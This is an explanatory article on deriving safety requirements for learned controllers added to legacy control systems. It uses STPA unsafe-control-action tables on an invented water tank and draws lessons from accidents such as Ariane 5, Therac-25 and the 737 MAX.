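# Specifying safety requirements for learned components in upgraded legacy control systems

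## Old control systems, learned components and what a safety requirement is

A control system is the equipment that keeps a physical process, such as the water level in a reservoir or the attitude of an aircraft, in the state its operators want. Many control systems in plants, aircraft and infrastructure have run for decades. Some owners now want to add learned components, whose behaviour comes from data instead of rules that an engineer wrote. A safety requirement states what the system, or one part of it, must or must not do to prevent harm to people and the loss of anything valuable. Writing one takes knowledge of the old system and the new component, and also a view of how accidents happen, because equipment can contribute to an accident while working exactly as specified.

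### The control loop

A control system consists of loops, each with a sensor, a controller and an actuator. The sensor measures a physical property of the process and sends the reading to the controller. The controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and uses a control algorithm to work out a command. The actuator, such as a valve or a motor, carries out the command and so changes the process. The sensor then measures the result, and the cycle repeats. This account comes from the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) by NIST, the US standards institute, where operational technology means programmable equipment that acts on the physical world.

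In their handbook on hazard analysis, Leveson and Thomas (2018) illustrate the loop with a thermostat and add another element, the process model, which is the information about the state of the process that a controller uses to choose its next command. A thermostat's process model may hold little more than the latest room temperature. The process model in an aircraft's flight computer must include, among other things, whether the aircraft is in the air or on the ground.

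A process model can be wrong even when all the hardware is sound. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) describes several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, in which operators commanded a valve to move and saw an indication that it had moved when it had not. The indicator was wired to show only that power had reached the valve.

Controllers can also act before feedback arrives, which engineers call feedforward control. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a driver who presses the accelerator at the foot of a hill, before the car has begun to slow. A controller that fills a tank ahead of a forecast rise in demand works in the same way, and it depends on the forecast being right.

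### What makes a control system "legacy"

A legacy control system is one that has been in service for years, often with incomplete documentation, and that its owner modifies instead of replacing. NIST puts the usual lifetime of deployed control technology at 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computing, and notes that a whole system can last more than 20. Over that time, the original designers retire or change jobs, the vendor stops supporting the hardware, and maintenance staff patch the code to meet needs that the original design did not cover.

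The controller in an old control system is often a programmable logic controller, an industrial computer that stores instructions for logic, timing and regulation. It may have no spare memory or computing power for new functions. It may also keep no error log, so later engineers have little record of how it has behaved.

Many plants also have a second set of equipment used only to stop the process when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. Engineers call such a stop a trip. Designers traditionally kept this equipment physically and logically separate from the ordinary controller, so that a fault in the controller could not disable the trip. In an old plant, this equipment may be just a switch and a relay wired straight to the actuator, with no software. Some newer products combine control and trip functions in one device.

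Owners usually upgrade an old control system rather than replace it because stopping it is expensive. Many industrial processes run continuously, so an outage needs days or weeks of planning, and both the vendor and the user must test new software thoroughly before it is installed. NIST finds it "much more common" for an owner to improve or extend an existing system than to design a new one.

Owners eventually replace whole control systems as platforms age and vendor support ends, but they still have to find out what the old equipment did. *How to approach design for ICS replacements in operating facilities*, a guide by the control engineer Billy Fox in the trade magazine Consulting-Specifying Engineer, describes projects in which the old and new industrial control systems (ICS) run side by side while engineers move controllers across one process area at a time. Where documents are missing,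 Fox advises designers to use the old system's code, its historical trends and alarms, and workshops with the staff to work out what it was meant to do.

### Learned components

A learned component is a part whose input-output behaviour came from fitting to data, or from trial and error in training. Neural networks are the main example. In aviation, NASA (2024) calls these parts "machine learnt components" and "learning-enabled components". An engineer can read a conventional control program line by line and compare it with a drawing of the plant. With a neural network, the engineer writes the training procedure, which produces the many numbers that determine what the component does.

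In supervised learning, the training data pair each input with a known correct output, called the label. Training adjusts the component until its outputs closely match the labels, and the component then applies the same mapping to new inputs. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, gives image recognition as an example, with "pedestrian" as a possible label. In a waterworks, the inputs might be the hour, the weekday and the outdoor temperature, and the label might be the metered demand. Training constrains the component only where there are data, so if the records contain no burst main, the demand forecast will not account for one.

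Reinforcement learning uses no labels. A program acts in an environment, often a simulated one, and receives a numerical reward after its actions. Training changes the program to increase the total reward over time. The result is a control law that maps observed states to control actions, so it can replace the hand-written control algorithm in the loop. The National Academies describe a racing drone trained this way that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After the track changed slightly, the human champions easily outflew the drone because what it had learned did not carry over to the new course.

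The reward also needs care when safety is at stake. An engineer can subtract points each time a tank overflows, but if the savings are large enough to outweigh the penalty, training can settle on a control law that overflows the tank now and then and still earns a high total.

### Accidents in which nothing broke

Traditional hazard analysis looks for chains of failures. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, moisture gets into a pressure tank and corrodes the steel, the weakened wall ruptures under pressure, and the fragments injure someone. Engineers prevent the accident by breaking the chain, for instance with a thicker wall or a barrier around the tank. The approach suits accidents that begin with a part failing.

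NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost even though its legs, sensors and software all met their specifications. The craft was descending on its engines, and its software was programmed to shut them down as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. When the legs unfolded, the sensors produced a brief false signal. Engineers knew that this would happen, but the software requirements did not mention it. Leveson and Thomas suggest that it was left out because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage, and its developers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software treated the signal as a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, puts the impact at 50 miles per hour.

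A more ordinary example comes from the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Every parked car on a ferry moves with its engine off, so the rental cars disabled themselves, and the ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived. The device did exactly what its maker intended, but in surroundings its maker had not considered. A new part in an upgraded system can cause trouble in the same way.

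Leveson built her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), to cover such cases. It treats safety as a control problem. A system has safety constraints, which are limits on its behaviour, and an accident happens when one of them is not adequately enforced. For the lander, the constraint was that the craft must not hit the surface with more than a certain force. In the model, broken parts are one of several reasons why enforcement can fail.

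Thomas lists four conditions for control, which he takes from the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it and a model of it. On the lander, the observation was misleading, so the process model indicated that the craft had landed while it was still in the air.

Enforcement does not always require a controller. Leveson distinguishes passive controls, which protect by their presence, from active controls, which must detect a dangerous condition, measure it, interpret the measurement and respond before the loss occurs. Old railway signals had weighted arms that fell to "stop" if the cable snapped. A digital signal has to detect its own broken link and respond. Modernisation often replaces passive protection with active protection. Owners gain flexibility and range, but the protection can fail in more ways.

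### Requirements, goals and reliability figures

Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something behaves as specified over time under given conditions. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that produces its chemicals every day while leaking toxins is therefore reliable but unsafe, while an unreliable machine that often stops can still be safe if it always stops in a harmless state.

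Safety and reliability can even conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does, it bursts at a higher pressure and causes more damage. Reliability also depends on what the specification requires. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance.

The National Academies use a less absolute definition, in which a system is safe when its risk, a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, is below a level that society tolerates. Industry often expresses the dependability it expects of a system as a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. The committee gives traffic lights as an example of level 1 and electronic flight controls as an example of level 4. In practice, engineers need both a constraint that states what must not happen and a risk target that sets how sure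 they must be that it won't. A high integrity level does not help if the constraint is wrong. The lander's software, for example, would have cut the engines early no matter how dependable its processor was.

A performance goal is different again, because it concerns how well the system does its job. Machine-learning research largely pursues such goals. The National Academies cite a best score of 97.0% on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, and contrast this attention to single components with the safety engineer's concern for the combined system. An average score does not show which 3% of cases go wrong, or whether they are the dangerous ones.

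Constraints on a whole system become useful to a designer once they are translated into constraints on individual parts. Leveson gives the example of a chemical reactor whose temperature must stay below a limit. The designers choose to cool it with a condenser, so water must flow through the condenser whenever catalyst enters the reactor. If software operates the valves, it must keep the water valve open whenever the catalyst valve is open, a requirement that an engineer can test. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the hazard analysis method built on STAMP, is a systematic way to derive requirements on each controller from unacceptable losses.

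### An invented tank

The running example is an invented water tank, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic. Water enters through an inlet valve and leaves through an outlet pump. An old programmable controller runs the valve. Electricity prices change through the day, and the owner wants a learned controller to schedule filling for the cheap hours.

| Part of the tank system | Figure |
|---|---|
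| Cross-section of the tank | 10 m² |
| Level at which it overflows | 5.0 m |
| Flow through the inlet valve | up to 0.2 m³/s |
| Flow through the outlet pump | 0.2 m³/s |
| Valve's response to a close command | nothing for 5 s, then linear closing over 15 s |
| Error of the level sensor | up to 0.05 m |
| Effect of running the pump dry | damage to the pump |

The level rises by 0.02 m every second when the valve is fully open and the pump is off, and falls at the same rate when the valve is shut and the pump is on. It stays constant when both are at full flow.

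For this tank, "the water must not rise above 5.0 m" and "the pump must not run dry" are safety constraints. "Cut the electricity bill by a tenth" would be a performance goal, and "the valve carries out at least 9,999 commands in 10,000" would be a reliability figure. The two safety constraints conflict because shutting the valve helps prevent an overflow but brings the tank closer to empty if the pump keeps running.

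Suppose the owner simply let the learned controller operate the valve, and in all the controller's training data the pump had been running during the cheap hours. One night the pump is off for maintenance. The level is 4.0 m, the price drops, and the controller opens the valve fully. The tank will overflow in 50 seconds unless something closes the valve in time, and the valve itself takes 20 seconds to shut. The sensor has read within its tolerance, the valve has moved as commanded, and the controller has met its specification if that specification covered only the electricity bill.

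Before the upgrade, the owner therefore has to decide which safety requirements the upgraded tank needs, and which of them can be assigned to the learned controller itself, given that nobody wrote its behaviour down.

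## From hazards to requirements: the table of unsafe control actions

STPA derives safety requirements in four steps. The analyst first identifies the losses and hazards, then draws the control structure, then works out when each command would be unsafe, and finally looks for why an unsafe command might occur or a safe one might not be carried out correctly. Every step except the second produces requirements.

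### Losses, hazards and system-level constraints

A loss can involve anything the stakeholders value. Leveson and Thomas list death and injury, damage to property, pollution, a failed mission and leaked data, among others. The stakeholders' choice fixes the scope of the analysis, because every later result must trace back to a loss on the list. The tank's owner names two:

- L-1: Escaping water injures people or damages property.
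- L-2: The outlet pump suffers damage.

A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. Leveson and Thomas separate hazards from losses so that engineers work on what they can control. The designers of a nuclear plant can prevent a release of radioactive material, even though they cannot control the wind direction. Likewise, the tank's engineers can keep the water in the tank, even though they cannot control who is standing beside it.

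- H-1: The water rises above 5.0 m. [L-1]
- H-2: The system draws water from an empty tank. [L-2]

The brackets link each hazard to its losses. Neither hazard mentions a faulty part. "Valve failure" is a possible cause of H-1, and an analyst who began there would miss overflows in which the valve works. Leveson and Thomas also warn against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since that makes the definition circular. They suggest grouping hazards once there are more than about seven to ten.

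Inverting a hazard gives a system-level constraint, so inverting H-1 and H-2 gives the tank's two safety constraints again. The tank must not overflow, and the pump must not run dry. Another kind of constraint applies when prevention has failed. If the water rises above 5.0 m, the system must detect this and limit the damage. None of these constraints mentions a float switch or a spillway, because specifying a solution this early could rule out a better one.

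### The control structure

The control structure is a diagram that places each controller above what it controls, with commands running down and feedback running up. In the tank's diagram, the operator is at the top, setting the target level and starting and stopping the pump. The inlet controller is below the operator and commands the valve, and the tank is at the bottom. A level signal and a pump status signal run up to the inlet controller.

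Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to label each box by its role instead of the device that performs it. The tank's diagram therefore has a box labelled "inlet controller", whether the controller is an old programmable one or a neural network. An owner can do this part of the analysis before deciding what to install, although a learned controller later adds its own causes of unsafe control actions.

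An arrow in the diagram means only that a channel exists. A command may still fail to arrive, and feedback may be late or wrong. To decide which feedback a controller needs, the analyst starts from its responsibilities. In the handbook's running aircraft example, a brake controller must pulse the brakes during a skid. Its process model must therefore include whether the aircraft is skidding, which requires wheel speeds as feedback. The tank's inlet controller must not let the tank empty while the pump is running, so it needs the pump's status. If the old controller has no such input, the analyst finds the gap at this step.

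### Four ways for a command to be unsafe

An unsafe control action (UCA) is a command that leads to a hazard in a stated context and a worst-case environment. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types:

1. The controller does not give the command, and a hazard follows.
2. The controller gives the command, and a hazard follows.
3. The controller gives a command that could have been safe, but too early, too late or in the wrong order.
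4. The controller holds the command too long or drops it too soon.

Only continuous commands can be held or dropped. The tank controller, for example, holds "open inlet" for as long as water should flow in, and closes the inlet by dropping that command. If a command also specifies an amount, such as how far to open the valve, the analyst also considers whether the amount is too large or too small.

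A well-formed entry has five parts: the source, the type, the command, the context and the link to a hazard. In "the inlet controller gives 'open inlet' while the level is at or above 4.70 m [H-1]", the source is the inlet controller, the type is "gives", the command is "open inlet", the context is a level at or above 4.70 m, and the link is [H-1]. The highest reading at which the controller can drop the command and still keep the water from passing 5.0 m is 4.70 m. The calculation is in a later section on enforcing safety limits.

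| Entry | Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | Not given | The inlet controller does not give "open inlet" while the pump is running and the level is at or below the low limit. [H-2] |
| UCA-2 | Given | The inlet controller gives "open inlet" while the level is at or above 4.70 m. [H-1] |
| UCA-3 | Given too late | The inlet controller gives "open inlet" more than TBD seconds after the level has fallen to the low limit with the pump running. [H-2] |
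| UCA-4 | Held too long | The inlet controller keeps giving "open inlet" after the level has risen to 4.70 m. [H-1] |
| UCA-5 | Dropped too soon | The inlet controller stops giving "open inlet" before the level is back above the low limit, while the pump is running. [H-2] |

The handbook uses "TBD" ("to be determined") as a placeholder for a number that must be set in later design work. The low limit is another such number.

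The overflow imagined earlier, in which the controller opened the inlet valve with the water at 4.0 m and the pump off, falls under UCA-4. Opening the valve at that level was harmless in itself. The hazard came from holding the open command after the water reached 4.70 m, 35 seconds later.

Leveson and Thomas describe two common mistakes in specifying the context. Some analysts write the outcome instead, as in "gives 'open inlet', resulting in an overflow", which leaves nothing to turn into a requirement. Others describe an error in the process model, as in "gives 'open inlet' when it wrongly registers a low level". That error is one cause of the unsafe command and belongs in the fourth step with the other causes.

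An unsafe control action belongs in the table even if a safeguard already exists, because in the worst case the safeguard does not work. UCA-2, for example, would stay in the table even if the tank's valve had a hard-wired trip.

### Context tables

The four types help an analyst think of unsafe commands, but they do not supply the contexts. Thomas (2013) observed in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* that analysts had been choosing contexts ad hoc, and he replaced this with a procedure.

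The analyst begins by deriving process-model variables from the hazards. These variables are the facts that affect whether a command is safe. For a machine that treats tumours with a proton beam, one hazard is that the beam hits the wrong part of the patient. Where the beam hits depends on its target and on the patient's position, which in turn depends on the table's position and the patient's position on the table. Each level of this breakdown gives more detailed variables, and the analyst can trace all of them back to the hazard.

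Next, the analyst gives each variable a small set of values that covers every possibility. A train's speed can take any number of values, but a door controller may need only "stopped" and "moving". It is easy to miss a value. Thomas notes that "open" and "closed" seem to be a complete set for a door, but they omit a door that is partly open.

The context table then lists every combination of values. For each row, the analyst decides whether it would be hazardous to give the command, to give it too early or too late, or to withhold it. This also makes vague entries precise enough for an engineer to design against. For example, "the space station's arm captures the vehicle too early" becomes "the arm captures the vehicle while the vehicle's thrusters are on".

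Thomas expresses the step from table to requirement in logic. For a given controller and command, let c be a context, and define three functions:

- HP(c) is true if giving the command in context c leads to a hazard.
- HNP(c) is true if not giving the command in context c leads to a hazard.
- R(c) is true if the controller is required to give the command in context c.

For a requirement R to be acceptable, R(c) must be false in any context c where giving the command is hazardous (HP(c) is true), and true in any context where withholding it is hazardous (HNP(c) is true). A program can search the table and fill in R by these rules, except in contexts where giving and withholding the command are both hazardous. No R can satisfy both rules there, so a consistency check looks for these contexts. Thomas treats such a row as a fundamental design flaw if the same hazard follows either way, and as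 a conflict between safety goals if the hazards differ.

He tried the method on a valve in a nuclear power plant. Closing the valve shuts off the steam line from a steam generator. This contains some leaks but also stops the generator from cooling the reactor. The table had 16 rows, one for each combination of four yes-or-no conditions: whether a steam generator tube had ruptured, whether the feedwater pipe was leaking, whether the steam line was leaking, and whether other systems could provide enough cooling. In the seven rows that combined a leak or rupture with inadequate cooling from other systems, closing the valve and leaving it open were both hazardous.

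After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, Thomas found that earlier safety analyses might not have covered these seven rows for this valve. The working consensus was to leave the valve open in one row and close it in the other six. Existing controllers did not take the other cooling systems into account and might close the valve after any rupture. Thomas presents these answers as provisional assumptions for experts to review, but the case study still supports using the method to identify such questions.

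### The tank's eight contexts

H-1 and H-2 both concern the level, so the level is the first variable. The second is the state of the pump, because the level depends on what flows in and out. The third is whether the level signal is valid, because a controller can respond only to what it receives. Thomas's *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis* handles missing information similarly, by including "unknown" among the values of each variable.

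| Row | Level | Pump | Level signal | Giving "open inlet" | Withholding "open inlet" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 4.70 m | running | valid | no hazard | H-2 |
| 2 | below 4.70 m | stopped | valid | no hazard | no hazard |
| 3 | at or above 4.70 m | running | valid | H-1 | no hazard |
| 4 | at or above 4.70 m | stopped | valid | H-1 | no hazard |
| 5 | below 4.70 m | running | invalid | H-1 | H-2 |
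| 6 | below 4.70 m | stopped | invalid | H-1 | no hazard |
| 7 | at or above 4.70 m | running | invalid | H-1 | H-2 |
| 8 | at or above 4.70 m | stopped | invalid | H-1 | no hazard |

Row 3 is strict because the pump may stop at any moment. While the pump runs, the inlet can at most match the outflow, so the level does not rise. If the pump stops when the level is 4.90 m, the tank overflows in five seconds, before the valve has begun to move. Withholding the command in row 3 is harmless, because at 4.70 m the tank holds almost four minutes of water for the pump, and the controller receives a valid reading as the level falls.

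In the last four rows, the controller cannot determine whether the level is above or below 4.70 m. Opening the inlet at a true level of 2 m does no immediate harm, whether or not the sensor works. But the controller receives the same inputs in rows 5 and 7, so it must behave the same way in both, and both rows get the worse of the two verdicts. The same applies to rows 6 and 8.

The table adds two entries that the earlier one lacked:

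- UCA-6: The inlet controller gives "open inlet" while the level signal is invalid. [H-1]
- UCA-7: The inlet controller does not give "open inlet" while the level signal is invalid and the pump is running. [H-2]

These two contradict each other in rows 5 and 7, which is the kind of conflict the consistency check is meant to detect. No rule for the inlet valve alone can resolve it, but stopping the pump can, because that moves the tank into row 6 or 8, where a closed inlet is safe. Stopping the pump also interrupts the water supply. If the owner had listed lost supply as a third loss, stopping the pump would itself be hazardous, and the engineers might add a second level sensor instead.

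The problem in row 1 is instead that the level variable is too coarse. Withholding the command there is hazardous because "below 4.70 m" includes a nearly empty tank. Read literally, though, the row requires the controller to fill the tank whenever the pump is running and the level is below 4.70 m, which would defeat the owner's plan to buy electricity when it is cheap. Splitting the variable at the low limit gives three bands of level and a table of 12 rows. In the middle band, with a valid signal, neither giving nor withholding the command is hazardous, so the controller can choose based on the price of electricity.

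### Writing the constraints

The analyst inverts each UCA to get a controller constraint. With the low limit added and the conflict resolved, the tank's constraints are as follows.

- C-1: The inlet controller must not give "open inlet" while the level reading is at or above 4.70 m. [UCA-2, UCA-4]
- C-2: The inlet controller must not give "open inlet" while the level signal is invalid. [UCA-6]
- C-3: If the pump is running and the level signal is valid, the inlet controller must give "open inlet" within TBD seconds after the reading falls to the low limit, and must hold it until the reading is back above that limit. [UCA-1, UCA-3, UCA-5]
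- C-4: The pump must stop within TBD seconds after the level signal becomes invalid. [UCA-7]

The UCAs refer to the true level, while the constraints refer to the sensor reading, because a tester can check a controller only against its inputs. The value of 4.70 m already allows for the sensor's error. The missing numbers can be calculated from the physics of the tank. For instance, if the low limit were 0.5 m, the pump would empty the tank from that level in 25 seconds with the inlet closed, or slightly less if the sensor reads high, so C-4 would need a shorter time.

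C-4 applies to whatever controls the pump, so an analysis that began with the inlet controller has produced a requirement for another part of the plant.

Thomas also applies the method to performance goals. Another function, FP(c), is true if the system needs the command in context c to do its job, and a second check looks for contexts where FP(c) and HP(c) are both true. If the owner's savings plan called for filling the tank to 4.90 m during cheap hours, the check would reveal the conflict with C-1 before anyone trained a controller to follow the plan.

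The same logic can be used to generate a formal specification automatically. Thomas uses SpecTRM-RL, a language that sets out conditions in a table. For a train door, the generated table requires the "open" command when the train has stopped and at least one of three other conditions holds: the train is aligned with the platform, there is an emergency, or the door is closing on a person. The first of these comes from the door's ordinary function and the other two from safety.

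*Formal analysis of safety and security requirements of critical systems*, by Howard, Butler and colleagues, follows an extended STPA with mathematical proof. It translates the results of the STPA into Event-B, a modelling language based on set theory. In Event-B, an event is a change of state, a guard is a condition that must hold before the event can occur, and an invariant is a statement that must always be true. Most commands become events, and the constraints typically become guards or invariants. For the tank, "open inlet" would be an event with two guards, "the reading is below 4.70 m" and "the signal is valid". "The level is at most 5.0 m" would be an invariant.

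The Rodin software tools then help the analyst prove that no event breaks an invariant. They can also search for a sequence of events that breaks one, and for deadlocks, which are states in which the guards block every event. Howard and colleagues point out that adding constraints can create deadlocks. For example, a model of the tank that forbade both opening and closing the inlet in row 5 could deadlock.

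A proof of this kind is only as reliable as the model. If the valve in the model closes instantly, the tools will accept a guard that lets the inlet stay open until the water reaches 4.99 m. In the real tank, the water would keep rising while the valve closed.

### Loss scenarios

In the fourth step, the analyst looks for ways the tank could still come to harm. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons for an unsafe control action: the controller's hardware fails, its control algorithm is flawed, another controller sends it an unsafe input, or its process model does not match the process. In their aircraft example, the brake controller may withhold braking after touchdown because the wheel speed drops briefly to zero while the anti-skid function is working, and the process model then shows that the aircraft has stopped. The analyst also looks for cases where the actuator does not carry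 out a safe command from the controller.

*STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) gives this search a fixed structure. The analyst considers what could go wrong in four cases: the controller's inputs are correct, the inputs are wrong or missing, a safe command does not reach the process correctly, or the process itself responds badly. In each case, the analyst starts with a broad scenario and adds detail only if no solution is apparent.

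For the tank, take UCA-4 with a wrong input. The inlet is open, the pump is off, and the level sensor freezes at 4.20 m. The signal still looks electrically healthy, so the controller accepts it as valid. Its process model stays at 4.20 m, it keeps giving "open inlet", and the tank overflows. Judged by its inputs, the controller has complied with every constraint so far, so the scenario calls for another:

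- C-5: If the inlet has been fully open and the pump stopped for 10 seconds, and the reading has risen by less than 0.10 m in that time, the inlet controller must treat the level signal as invalid. [UCA-4]

The water rises by 0.20 m in those 10 seconds. The first reading may be up to 0.05 m too high and the last up to 0.05 m too low, so a sensor within its tolerance shows a rise of at least 0.10 m. A smaller measured rise means the sensor is faulty, and C-2 then requires the controller to drop the command.

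C-5 works if the sensor freezes at 4.20 m, but it takes effect too late if the sensor freezes just below 4.70 m. In that case the tank fills unnoticed for 10 seconds and the water rises another 0.20 m, which the 4.70 m limit does not allow for. The tank therefore also needs a way to detect high water that does not depend on this sensor.

### How STPA compares with other methods

The established methods start from parts, undesired events or process parameters rather than from control actions. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) records how each part can fail and with what effect. Fault tree analysis works back from one undesired event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) combines process parameters with guide words such as "no" and "more", and looks for the causes of each resulting deviation.

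On the tank, FMEA would identify a valve that sticks open and a sensor that freezes, but it would probably miss what happened on the night when every part worked. A HAZOP team might well have found that case under "more level", since a stopped outlet pump is an obvious cause, but would still have had to work out what it meant for the controller's logic.

Leveson and Thomas write that in every evaluation against fault trees, FMECA, event trees and HAZOP, STPA found all the causes that the older methods had found and many more, often involving software or parts that had not failed. They add that it took much less time and money. They give no counts of causes, analysts or hours, and both played a large part in developing the method.

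The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the US power industry, ran a more demanding test using a high-pressure coolant injection system. This system pumps water into a reactor that is losing coolant while still under pressure. Thomas describes the test as a blind study of several methods to see which could identify the accident, but he gives no scores. Leveson and Thomas report, without naming the studies, that when evaluators did not tell the analysts about a past accident, in some cases only STPA led to its cause.

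Keeping the accident secret matters, because hindsight makes causes look obvious. But a test based on one accident gives each method only one hit or miss, so it cannot separate the merits of STPA from the skill of the people who used it. EPRI concluded more cautiously from its own research on digital controls in nuclear plants that no single method in its current form could deal with all the hazards. Engineers have since combined STPA with fault trees in a hybrid method.

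Two other cases come from practice. After the US missile defence system had been through standard hazard analyses, two people spent three months applying STPA to it and found so many flaws that deployment slipped by six months. The Japanese space agency, JAXA, tried STPA on an unmanned spacecraft and found every hazard in the existing fault tree analysis, plus others. STPA came second in both cases, and a second analysis with any method might have found something new. A fairer test would give equally skilled teams using different methods the same system and the same number of hours, and would count false leads as well as real hazards.

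VTT, the Finnish technical research centre, has also compared STPA with fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP for nuclear plant control systems, but it reviewed the methods rather than testing them in a blind trial.

### Criticisms and replies

Critics often object that STPA gives no probabilities. The tank's table shows an owner with a limited budget that UCA-2 and UCA-5 are both unsafe, but not which is more likely. The standard reply is that such numbers would be unreliable anyway. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, an earlier report with the same title as his thesis, argues that software does not wear out. When it behaves unsafely, it is following instructions that were flawed from the start. For human error, analysts rely on simulators, which cannot reproduce the pressure of a real emergency, or on experts,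 whose estimates are usually overconfident and differ widely.

This reply is convincing for a mistake in the control logic but weaker for the tank's valve and sensor, which wear out and have measurable failure rates. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they lead to, which accounts for severity but not likelihood. An owner who must show that a protective function meets a target failure rate therefore needs another method alongside STPA.

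Another criticism is that nobody can prove an analysis complete. Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete", and a context table covers every combination of the values in it, but the analyst can still leave out variables. Even the list of types has changed. Thomas reports that early applications did not consider commands held too long, and that this category was added in 2011 after his procedure revealed cases that analysts had missed.

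Simple slips also occur. In the nuclear study's table for withholding the "close" command, rows 1 and 9 are identical as printed, so one of the 16 combinations is missing. This probably does no harm, since leaving the valve open is safe when nothing leaks. Software could easily detect the repeated row, but it could not detect a missing variable in the same way.

The search for loss scenarios is even more open-ended. Thomas lists 14 applications of his newer, structured approach in aviation, cars, space, nuclear power and software, and reports that each one revealed scenarios or causes that had previously gone unnoticed. This supports the new approach, but it also shows that earlier analyses had gaps. He argues that the formal structure could eventually make it possible to prove that the scenarios cover every case.

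The size of the table is a practical problem. Ten two-valued variables give 1,024 rows for a single command, and for each row the analyst has to judge whether giving the command would be hazardous and whether withholding it would be. Thomas offers several remedies. Analysts can start with broad variables, such as "emergency" for anything that requires passengers to leave the train, and add detail later. They can merge rows in which a variable makes no difference, as in the train-door table, where one row for a moving train stands for eight contexts. They can also write general rules and let software apply them, and a few such rules have filled tables with hundreds of rows. Someone must still check the rules, because a wrong rule puts the same error in every row it applies to.

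Critics also object that the result depends on the analyst. Thomas concedes that his procedure relies on the user to identify the relevant variables and values. He answers that every method of hazard analysis involves this task, and that it is better to do it openly, where a reviewer can notice what is missing. For the scenario step, he claims better consistency and less dependence on the analyst, but with more rules and longer training.

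In the tank example, an analyst who left out just one variable, the validity of the level signal, would have produced a four-row table with no conflicts and missed both C-2 and C-4. The designers of a new plant can usually say which variables matter, but in an old plant the only record of a variable may be a line in the old controller's code or a relay in its cabinet.

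## Finding what the old system enforces before changing it

The program in the tank's old controller has a line that blocks "open inlet" whenever the pump is off, but no drawing, manual or requirements document mentions it. This is an unwritten constraint, a limit that the old system enforces through code, hardware or habit but that nobody recorded as a requirement. If the owner orders a new controller from the documents alone, the supplier can satisfy all of them and still leave out the limit.

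Hardware can enforce limits without any control logic. For example, a narrow pipe limits how fast a tank fills, and replacing it with a wider one removes that limit. Operators' habits can also be safeguards. If an operator always looks at the gauge before starting a pump, an upgrade that starts the pump automatically removes that check.

The designers of a new plant choose its constraints and equipment together. In an upgrade, most of the equipment stays. The staff have adapted to how the old part behaved, and the alarm limits and neighbouring controllers have been adjusted to suit it. New technology can also bring hazards. In a draft guide, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI, 2021), which represents the US nuclear industry, warned that moving functions from analogue to digital equipment can create systematic failures. These failures result from the design, so they recur whenever the same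 conditions do.

### Three accidents after reuse or modification

Investigators have traced several well-known accidents to parts that engineers reused or modified without the limits that had kept them safe. None of the three accidents below involved a learned component, and because all three are failures, they cannot show how often reuse succeeds.

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight in June 1996, about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, reported the following month and traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and motion. The system ran software carried over from Ariane 4, including a routine that aligned it before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This allowed a quick restart of an interrupted countdown on Ariane 4 but had no purpose on Ariane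 5.

The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which cannot hold values above 32,767. The programmers had left three of seven such variables unprotected against overflow, partly to limit processor load. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, so the number overflowed and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran identical software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles to their limits.

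Ariane 4's trajectory had kept the number in range, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements. The accident is strong evidence that a part can be safe only because of the conditions it operates in. It is weaker evidence about learned components, because an engineer who knew the new trajectory could have found the fault by reading the code, and a neural network has no line of code that would show such a fault.

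The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents between 1985 and 1987. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits that monitored the beam and mechanical interlocks that prevented an unsafe set-up. The Therac-25's designers left out much of this hardware and relied on software for the same checks, reusing some routines from earlier machines. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation of the accidents in 1993.

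One fault in the Therac-25 appeared when an operator edited the treatment settings within about eight seconds. A physicist in Chicago later found a related fault in the Therac-20, where it had only been a nuisance because the protective hardware blew a fuse or tripped a breaker. The Therac-20's good record reflected its software and hardware together, so it gave no support for running the software without that hardware. The case is a good argument for listing what each old device prevents before removing it. Leveson and Turner also found poor software practice, cryptic error messages and a slow response to complaints, so the missing interlocks can't be singled out as the cause.

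Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. MCAS originally activated only when both the angle and the g-force were high, and it could move the horizontal stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended the function to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A single angle sensor could then trigger it. On the Indonesian flight that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

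The upgrade also changed a cutout that pilots relied on. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the electric trim from driving the nose down. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled the cutout whenever MCAS was active.

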